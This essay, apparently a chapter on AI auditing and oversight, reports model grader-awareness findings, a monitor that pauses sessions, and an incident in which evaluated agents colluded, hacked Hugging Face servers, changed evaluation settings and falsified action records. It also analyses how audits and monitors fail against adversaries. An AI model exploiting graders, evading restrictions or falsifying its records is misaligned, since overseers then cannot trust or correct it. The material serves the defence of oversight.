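Small losses add up even if everyone is honest. If each of the six handovers preserves 95% of serious findings, only about 74% reach the end. Delaying a finding so that it reaches the committee even a day after the release keeps it from affecting the decision, just as deleting it would. Delay is probably also the hardest kind of interference to prove, because asking for one more test is often reasonable.

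### One finding from observation to publication

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June 2026, describes a finding in enough detail to trace most of the path from it to a decision. During training, the model sometimes seemed aware of how it would be graded.

Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training. A Claude-based system grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. A probe meant to detect boredom had flagged one of these, in which the model exploited its graders. A company that sent each alert only to a specialist in that probe's subject might have missed the exploit.

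To measure the model's awareness of being graded, researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's text in each coding transcript. They ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the activations at those tokens and had Claude judge the resulting explanations. Most of the awareness seemed harmless, since the explanations only mentioned that a grader existed. In some cases, though, the model seemed to be choosing its actions to please the grader.

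The researchers then tried other methods. Probes gave higher scores to the transcripts that the NLA picked out, which supported the finding. Sparse autoencoders could not measure it. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the NLA, but both measures rose during training.

When the researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model's reward fell, and it did less of what graders seemed to reward: presenting minor decisions as judgment calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and saying that it had followed instructions. In transcripts of real use inside Anthropic, awareness of grading was low.

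Anthropic did not change training in direct response to the results. It concluded that they were no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that developers should monitor models' awareness of being graded, because too much of it could affect how training carries over to real use.

An outsider can check whether this conclusion follows from the published evidence. It mostly does, but Anthropic has no direct evidence on whether awareness of grading makes a model more willing to exploit tasks in general. The card describes an experiment that could test this by strengthening the signal and looking for more exploitation, but gives no result. Anthropic relies on its other alignment tests to show that there is no such effect, and acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested might compromise those tests.

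Outsiders can't check the rest. The analysis used another version of the model, which differed from the released one in important ways that Anthropic doesn't specify in the card. Readers can't examine the transcripts or the full criteria that Anthropic used to decide which coding environments had a high risk of grader exploitation. Anthropic also doesn't say in its account who decided against changing the training, or whether anyone disagreed.

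The executive summary is worded more mildly than the detailed section. According to the detailed section, the model leaves its awareness of grading unspoken "almost all of the time", but the summary describes awareness of tests and grading as "not always verbalized". This difference may be innocent, since the summary covers more than one finding, but someone who read only the summary would probably overestimate how much the model's text reveals.

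Anthropic revised the card two days after publication and listed the changes, which included removing a footnote about the alignment of models with an earlier version of one safeguard. Publishing such a list is good practice, but a reader needs a copy of the original card to check that the list is complete.

### A monitor that can pause the work

A finding is more likely to matter if the system stops the work before anyone debates the finding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model acted outside its restrictions in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

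OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session as well as individual actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

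This path is short because nobody has to persuade a manager before the session stops. The main weakness is that the user wants the work finished and may press "continue" too quickly. For serious alerts, someone with no stake in the task should decide whether to continue. OpenAI published no detection rate or false-positive rate for the monitor, and the replayed sessions didn't always unfold as they had the first time, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was. The monitor reviews a session's progress, but a developer could also let a probe pause sessions.

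### The July incident and METR's investigation

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says the agents later changed evaluation settings on its own systems. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed more interested in learning how the evaluation was scored than in stealing answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

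Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for what they needed.

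Asking OpenAI for data worked fairly well. The investigators had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set after they pointed out that these were incomplete. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any investigator who depends on a company for data should make a similar check.

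The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but acknowledged that it might have missed one.

The seven questions that OpenAI and METR agreed on didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or the later compromise of its systems. According to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but the questions didn't cover these earlier incidents either. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but because of these limits it contains very little about OpenAI's reporting channels. It doesn't establish when OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem,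 whom they told or how long anyone took to act.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR added a useful statement at the top saying that, except where marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Any evaluator whose access depends on an invitation has the same reason to soften its criticism, but evaluators rarely say so openly.

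A broader investigation would also examine what in training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. A narrower first investigation could provide basic facts sooner.

### The October dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI's statement didn't specify what each of them had done.

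Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a longer account. They say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. They say that Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By their account, Wang had asked the company to remove her access to an executive's account, accidentally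 opened a sensitive email through that access, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by an advocate for AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous, which is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. But both accounts give other employees a reason to hesitate before contacting an outside evaluator, because either three experienced people broke clear rules or the rules were so unclear that anyone could break them by mistake. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case.

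### What the law covers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

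- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deception category is the only one that could apply before anyone is hurt, and it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke it. A suspicious pattern in a model's activations therefore doesn't seem to be a reportable incident by itself. It could be part of one if the model had deceived the developer in ordinary use and the activations helped show that this was deception and not a mistake. Most findings from an audit with planted temptations would fall outside the definition.

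The law is more useful when a company misdescribes a finding. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A finding about a model's internals can meet that standard if it is serious enough. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting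 channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter.

METR and other private evaluators are not on the list of protected recipients, so an employee who takes a finding straight to one of them can't rely on this part of SB 53, although other laws might protect the employee.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Even a worrying finding about activations is not a serious incident if it has led to none of these.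 Providers must still evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, so the finding may belong in the risk assessment.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report directly to an authority. It protects going public only in certain circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on an earlier report. Someone who believes that a provider left a dangerous finding out of a required risk assessment could report that as a breach, but they would have a much weaker case if they only disagreed with the provider's interpretation of an activation.

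Neither law forces a company to tell a regulator about every alarming audit result, so most findings depend on the company's own rules.

### Logs that reveal changes

An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete old ones. A hash chain makes violations visible. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that auditors use to check a weights file, but calculates each one from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

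*H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

You can check a toy version by hand. The fingerprint starts at 0. For each entry, you multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the entry and keep the last two digits. Suppose somebody later lowers the severity in the second entry from 8 to 2.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe flags transcript 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412, so 12 | 12 |
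| 2. Reviewer rates the severity at 8 (later changed to 2) | 12 × 7 + 8 = 92 | 12 × 7 + 2 = 86 |
| 3. Reviewer sends the case to 3 committee members | 92 × 7 + 3 = 647, so 47 | 86 × 7 + 3 = 605, so 05 |

Anyone who kept the final fingerprint, 47, can tell that the log has changed. In this toy version, a cheat could easily find another set of entries with the same final fingerprint, but a real hash function makes that impractical. A real log would also include the full text and time of each entry.

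The chain doesn't help if the person who changes the log also controls every copy of the fingerprints, because they can recalculate the whole chain. They could also delete the last entry and leave a valid chain ending in 92. The company should therefore send the latest fingerprint every hour or every day to someone outside its control, such as an evaluator. The fingerprint of a detailed entry reveals almost nothing about its contents. If an entry is short enough to guess, the company can add a random string to it before hashing.

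A hash chain also preserves false entries, so a tamper-evident log would not have corrected the falsified actions in the July transcripts. Findings that nobody wrote down would also be missing from the chain. For fixed tests, attested audit runs can reduce the risk of false entries by tying each result to the model and code that produced it.

The other protection is to separate control of the logs from control of the models. The software that writes the logs should run where the model can't access it. The people who train models or approve releases shouldn't be able to edit the logs, because someone could bribe them, as in the German threat model.

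The timing of copies also matters, as the July incident shows. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored their messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. If an outside party had held daily fingerprints of the messages from earlier in the month, METR could have checked whether those messages were later changed.

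### Thresholds and deadlines

A company that decides how serious a finding is only after seeing it will be tempted to choose the answer that lets it launch. It should write down beforehand what kind of evidence stops a release, who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they miss the deadline. The default in that case should be to pause, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts.

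A sensible rule would combine methods, because evidence from a model's internals is often too uncertain for a simple rule such as "stop if the NLA mentions deception". For example, if an explanation tool and a held-out probe both indicate concealment in more than 1% of test transcripts, the company delays the release until someone outside the product team has investigated. If the company later has a good reason to change the 1% threshold, it should record the change, the reason and who approved it before it sees the next result.

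Legal deadlines need a definite starting point. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the log should show when a reviewer first recognised the incident. Otherwise a company could postpone the deadline by investigating for months before officially declaring a discovery.

### Outside evaluators and confidentiality

Researchers who can contact an outside evaluator directly can report a finding even if a manager would rather not pass it on. The evaluator needs named contacts among the researchers, and the researchers need written permission that specifies what they may share and with whom. The company can require them to record each conversation, but if a manager has to approve every message, that manager can block the finding.

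OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring under protocols that cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, and that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

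OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes it as a valuable voluntary step. The right to explain limits is especially important while access remains narrow, because it lets readers tell a clean result from one that the evaluators had no chance to test.

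Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A finding may contain users' conversations, details of an unfixed security flaw, or the list of features that a monitor relies on. California lawmakers accepted part of this argument when they exempted incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. Employees may also speak more freely to an evaluator if they know their names won't appear in the news.

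But these reasons mostly apply to the details. A company can usually publish a finding's existence, date and severity, and what it decided to do, without helping an attacker. It can give the evidence to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, and publish more once it has fixed the problem. If it removes something from the evaluator's report, the evaluator should be free to say that the removal was important, as METR was. The company shouldn't be the only judge of what is sensitive, because people whose work is being criticised can find it hard to tell embarrassing facts from dangerous ones.

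### Sending a test finding through the whole path

The planted cases used to test readers can also test everything that happens afterwards. The company creates a realistic finding, seals a description of it with an outside evaluator, and puts it into the ordinary stream of evidence. Then it records when the finding reaches each step and what it looks like when it gets there. Results at the invented company might look like this:

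| Event | Deadline after the alert | Time in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer opens the case | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The reviewer confirms it and rates its severity | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| The head of safety receives it | 1 day | 6 days |
| The release committee discusses it | 3 days | 8 days |
| The outside evaluator receives it | 7 days | Never |

The company would have counted this as a success if it had checked only whether the committee received the finding. The times show that the finding took almost six days to get from the reviewer to the head of safety, so the company should fix that handover first. It should also find out why the case never reached the evaluator, since the cause could be anything from a missing email address to a lawyer's objection.

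To check whether a finding was softened on its way to the committee, someone who hasn't seen the original can read only the committee's version and write down what they think the auditors found. If the original was "12 of 400 transcripts" and this person writes "nothing serious", the finding reached the committee in a form that no longer conveyed its meaning.

Someone independent should know about the test and be ready to end it before it affects a real release or causes a false report to a regulator. The company can test the last step by checking that staff prepared the correct report on time, without sending it to the regulator.

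Even if ten out of ten test findings arrive, the true loss rate could still be as high as 26%. Test findings may also get through more easily than real ones, because people who know that a finding is a test know it won't delay a launch. The company can make the test harder by sending some findings in the last week before a release, when a delay would be most unwelcome, and revealing that they were tests only after the committee has written down its decision.

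## How to combine the checks into one judgement

The release committee at the invented company must now make one decision from the results of five kinds of check. The table shows how well defended each link is. "Production test" means somebody has measured the defence on a deployed system, and "laboratory test" means researchers have measured it in an experiment. "Argument only" means there is good reason to expect the defence to work, but no published measurement.

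| Link | Reported interference | Access needed | Best-supported defence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training | Planted backdoors | Data or weight | Signed fingerprints, verified training records, and a trigger scanner that found 36 of 41 fixed-phrase backdoors | Laboratory test |
| Inputs and probes | Disguised requests from users who adapt | Query | A cascade with a probe and a text classifier, in which testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Production test |
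| Explanation tools | A false start that leaves false claims in the finished tool | Tool | Cases with known answers, then confirmation by a different method | Laboratory test |
| Readers | Odd but harmless habits that make innocent models look guilty | Weight | Planted and clean cases, and people who read the original transcripts | Laboratory test |
| Reporting channels | Falsified records of actions | Log | Log fingerprints held outside the company, and a pause by default | Argument only |

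For the cascade, only the figures for cost and refusals come from live traffic. The figure for attacks comes from paid testers.

The evidence on backdoors is a little broader than the table shows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. A probe may therefore sometimes catch misbehaviour caused by a backdoor that the scanner missed.

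Reporting channels have the least evidence to support them. The cryptography behind log fingerprints is sound, but no company appears to have published how often a reviewer's serious findings reach a committee.

### Links in series

The company claims that its audit would probably have found a concealed goal of certain named kinds. To test this, suppose that the model really has such a goal. Each link then has some chance of doing its job, provided that the earlier links did theirs. The invented values are 0.95 for weights and training, 0.70 for inputs and probes, 0.80 for explanation tools, 0.75 for readers and 0.90 for reporting channels. The links are in series, so a warning reaches the committee only if all five work:

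0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36

None of the five values looks alarming, but together they mean the audit would miss the goal almost two-thirds of the time, so the company can't say that the audit would probably find it.

The calculation also shows that money is better spent on the weakest link than on the strongest. Raising the weakest link from 0.70 to 0.85 brings the total to 44%, while making the strongest link perfect brings it only to 38%. A team might still be tempted to perfect the cryptographic check on the weights, because perfection seems achievable there.

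Multiplying the links' success rates is correct only if each rate is measured on cases where the earlier links succeeded. In practice, teams will measure the links separately. If some goals are hard to detect at every link, the failures will fall on the same few models, and the true overall success rate will be higher than the product. The same correlation makes a set of backups less reliable, because they tend to fail on the same models.

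### Lines of evidence in parallel

Suppose the company adds a behavioural line of evidence. A separate team puts the model in simulated situations and judges only what it does, without reading activations. This line works half the time, counting everything from the first test to the committee's meeting. The two lines are in parallel, which means that a warning from either is enough. If they fail independently, the chance of a warning is:

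1 − (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.68

A mediocre second line therefore does more than a large improvement to the weakest link of the first.

However, both teams probably report through the same managers, and that channel works only 90% of the time. Without the channel, the first line would work 40% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.90) and the behavioural line 56% (0.50 ÷ 0.90). At least one of them produces a finding 73% of the time, and the channel delivers 90% of those findings:

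0.90 × [1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.56)] ≈ 0.66

Sharing the channel lowers the total by only two percentage points here, but the loss grows as the company adds lines. With three behavioural lines instead of one, the total would be 92% if everything were independent and 85% with the shared channel. With ten, the two totals would be almost 100% and just under 90%. Extra lines can never raise the total above 90% with the shared channel, because every warning must pass through it and it loses one in ten.

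The link with the least published evidence limits all the others. To get past this limit, the company has to improve the channel or give one line a separate route, such as an outside evaluator who can report directly to the board.

Extra lines also bring extra false alarms. If each line wrongly flags 5% of clean models, two independent lines will flag almost 10% of them, and five will flag 23%. A warning from one line should therefore start an investigation and delay the release until the investigation ends, but it shouldn't cancel the release automatically.

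How much a clean result should reassure the committee depends on how likely the audit is to catch a concealed goal. Suppose that 10% of models like this one have a concealed goal, and ignore false alarms. If the audit would catch 36% of such goals, a clean result lowers the probability that this model has one from 10% to about 6.6%. A detection rate of 66% would lower it to 3.6%, and the 90% limit would lower it to 1.1%.

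### Failures with a common cause

Lines of evidence can fail together because they share a reporting channel, which the company's map shows, but also for reasons that no map shows, such as having the same designers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated, which means nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many failure modes.

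Reliability engineers have a simple model for cases between these extremes. They divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause, which disable every backup at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of failures with a common cause. It is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). If each of two lines fails with probability *q*, both fail with a probability of about:

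*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

The table applies this to lines that each fail 10% of the time. The descriptions in brackets are the paper's names for its scenarios.

| Beta factor | Two lines both fail | Five lines all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 5% (realistic) | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 20% (poorly separated) | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 50% (stressed) | 5.3% | 5.0% |

With a beta factor of 20%, three extra lines of defence barely reduce the risk, because common causes account for nearly all of what remains. Even a beta factor of 1% would raise Dung and Mai's risk figure from one in 10 billion to about one in 1,000.

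Typical beta factors are 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. AI-based checks share much more than that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case in software security, where models with the same origins write a program, defend it and test it. The model that writes the program introduces flaws that the defending model misses and the testing model never looks for.

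Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much AI checkers' errors overlap. They had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the rate at which both accept the same one is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

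Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. It averaged 0.25 for the models' written answers and 0.28 for probes on their activations, so using probes did not make the errors more independent. Probes did reduce the share of false statements that both models accepted, from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because each probe was more accurate.

When errors are rare, *ρ* and the beta factor are nearly equal. Errors were fairly common in this experiment, so the comparison is rough, but a correlation above 0.25 is far higher than an engineer would accept in a backup pump.

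Using models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose slightly. The formula shows why: if two checkers each miss 10% of cases, both miss 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. If the company instead keeps the same family, with a correlation of 0.36, and reduces each miss rate to 7%, both miss only 2.8%.

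Another company's model may still be worth using as a second reader, since it may be less biased towards the model under audit, but a developer shouldn't count it as an independent check. Models' errors may also overlap more as they improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Adding a different method may help more than adding a different model. Anthropic found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did.

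Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show two checkers a statement and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error. Auditors could do the same with "the model knew that its report was false" and "the model did not know". The rate at which both checkers accept both statements is a minimum for the rate of shared errors. The true rate can be much higher, because the method misses cases where both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one. Depending on the type of probe, the method caught between 5% and 77% of the shared errors.

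### Why averages mislead

The calculations so far treat failures as accidents. Suppose that the company's live monitor catches 95% of plain harmful requests, 90% of those in long documents, 85% of those in other languages and 40% of disguised ones. In last month's traffic, these made up 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of harmful requests, so the monitor caught about 90% overall. Once users learn that disguised requests get through, they will all send that kind, and the monitor will catch only 40%.

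Using an average also leads people to spend money in the wrong place. Improving detection of plain requests from 95% to 99% would raise the average by 2.8 points. Improving detection of disguised requests from 40% to 60% would raise it by only one point, but it would make the monitor much better against anyone trying to evade it.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes this argument about physical attacks. In its example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. The defender can protect one target heavily or both targets partly. A standard analysis predicts plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget protecting that target. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B will work switches to A when B looks hopeless. Against this attacker, protecting only B's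 target saves an expected 540,000 lives, while partly protecting both targets saves 576,000.

A defender's analysis can become wrong if attackers see it. For example, attackers who see a ranking of the most likely attacks may avoid those at the top. A company that publishes which inputs its monitor handles worst has a similar problem.

Brown and Cox recommend listing all the probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. For an audit, this means calculating a separate result for each adversary in the threat model, assuming the adversary takes the best route available. The next table gives these results for the invented company, including the behavioural line and the shared channel.

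| Who interferes | Best route | Chance that a warning arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 66% |
| Supplier of the explanation tool | Tools link falls from 0.80 to 0.10 | 52% |
| Supplier of training data | A hidden trigger reduces the weights link to 0.30 and the behavioural line to 0.10, before reporting | 19% |
| The model itself | Probes fall to 0.40, tools to 0.50 and the behavioural line to 0.05, before reporting | 17% |
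| Insider with access to the channel | Reporting falls from 0.90 to 0.20 | 15% |

If the company thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody interferes and a 2.5% chance of each kind of interference, the weighted average is 62%. The average alone doesn't show that in three cases the audit would miss the goal more than 80% of the time, so the committee should see the separate results alongside it.

The behavioural line largely makes up for a dishonest tool supplier because it doesn't use the tool, but it doesn't help against an insider who controls the channel. These comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages because the company can use them to decide which line to add next.

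Tests need a similar worst-case measure. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have succeeded only about 7% of the time, which sounds like good protection. Cunningham and colleagues report both the rate per attempt and the shortest time in which any tester found a serious vulnerability. That shortest time is the better guide to what one determined person could do.

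### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Small errors in the links can produce a large error in the total. If each of the five invented values could be wrong by 0.10 in either direction, the total for the first line could be anywhere from 19% to 61%. Errors of that size also make it uncertain which link is weakest, and it might be the readers rather than the probes.

High confidence is also hard to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would have needed 99.3% confidence in each component. For the same 95%, five links would need about 99% each, which is well beyond what the experiments on readers or explanation tools could support.

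Barrett and colleagues tried having language models estimate such probabilities using the Delphi method, which normally combines the judgements of a panel of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them independent, and a panel of similar models could consistently agree on a wrong number. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers are hard to obtain, but that trying to produce them improves the argument because people have to say what they doubt and how much it matters.

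A company can plant a goal, simulate a dishonest tool supplier, and count how often the audit still works, but it can't use this test to estimate how often real suppliers will be dishonest or which route they will choose. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox argue that defenders cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge only the attacker has. The figures in the table of adversaries avoid this problem because each one assumes that the interference happens. The problem does affect the 62% average, so the company should label that figure as a guess.

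The alternative is a qualitative safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers have adopted the term but little of the method. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and argue that nobody found a problem. The paper recommends starting the argument with the design and continuing it until the system goes out of use.

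This approach suits interpretability-based oversight because some of the best evidence is qualitative and doesn't fit naturally into a multiplication. For example, a developer can state that it never used a certain probe in training, or that the model has no access to the logs, and an outsider can check both statements.

Verbal ratings can be as opaque as numerical ones, though. When Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. A reader can't tell how large that difference is. The next month, the card for Claude Opus 5 compared the new model with Fable 5's "very low" rating, so a mistake in the first judgement could carry over to the second. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that a safety case may leave out important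 risks. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

It seems best to base the judgement on the argument and to use numbers within it. The company should give ranges for links it has tested with planted cases, say plainly when a value is a guess, and recalculate with the guesses changed. The exact value of a guess matters only if the decision changes somewhere in the range tried, in which case the committee knows what to measure next.

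### A statement of residual risk

The committee should record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the defences, as a claim that someone could later show to be wrong. A modest claim with good support is more useful than a sweeping one, and Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can often gain confidence by claiming less.

The statement needs an expiry date because attackers learn and evidence becomes outdated even if the model never changes. Some events should also trigger a review before that date. Anthropic already does something like this for new releases. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a section on how that model affects the analysis in Anthropic's latest Risk Report. If the expiry date passes without a new review, the developer should restrict the model until it completes one.

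The model statement below covers the invented company's audit. The company's live monitor needs a separate statement because the claim about it is different and so are the adversaries.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the model with the attached fingerprint had a concealed goal of a kind named in the audit plan, the audit would probably have warned the release committee. Our estimate is 66% if nobody interfered. |
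| Adversaries covered | A dishonest supplier of the explanation tool. The estimate falls to 52%, so the claim only just holds. |
| Adversaries excluded | A data supplier who planted a hidden trigger (19%), a model that works to hide its goal from us (17%), and an insider who controls the reporting channel (15%). The claim does not hold against any of them. |
| Evidence | Audits of copies with planted goals, and of clean copies; simulated interference by each adversary; ten test findings sent to the committee, of which nine arrived. We have no evidence about goals that develop gradually in training. |
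| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Events that reopen it | Any change to the weights, the explanation tool or the AI investigator; new permissions for the model; a planted goal that the audit misses after previously catching it; a published attack on any method we used; an outside evaluator's objection. |
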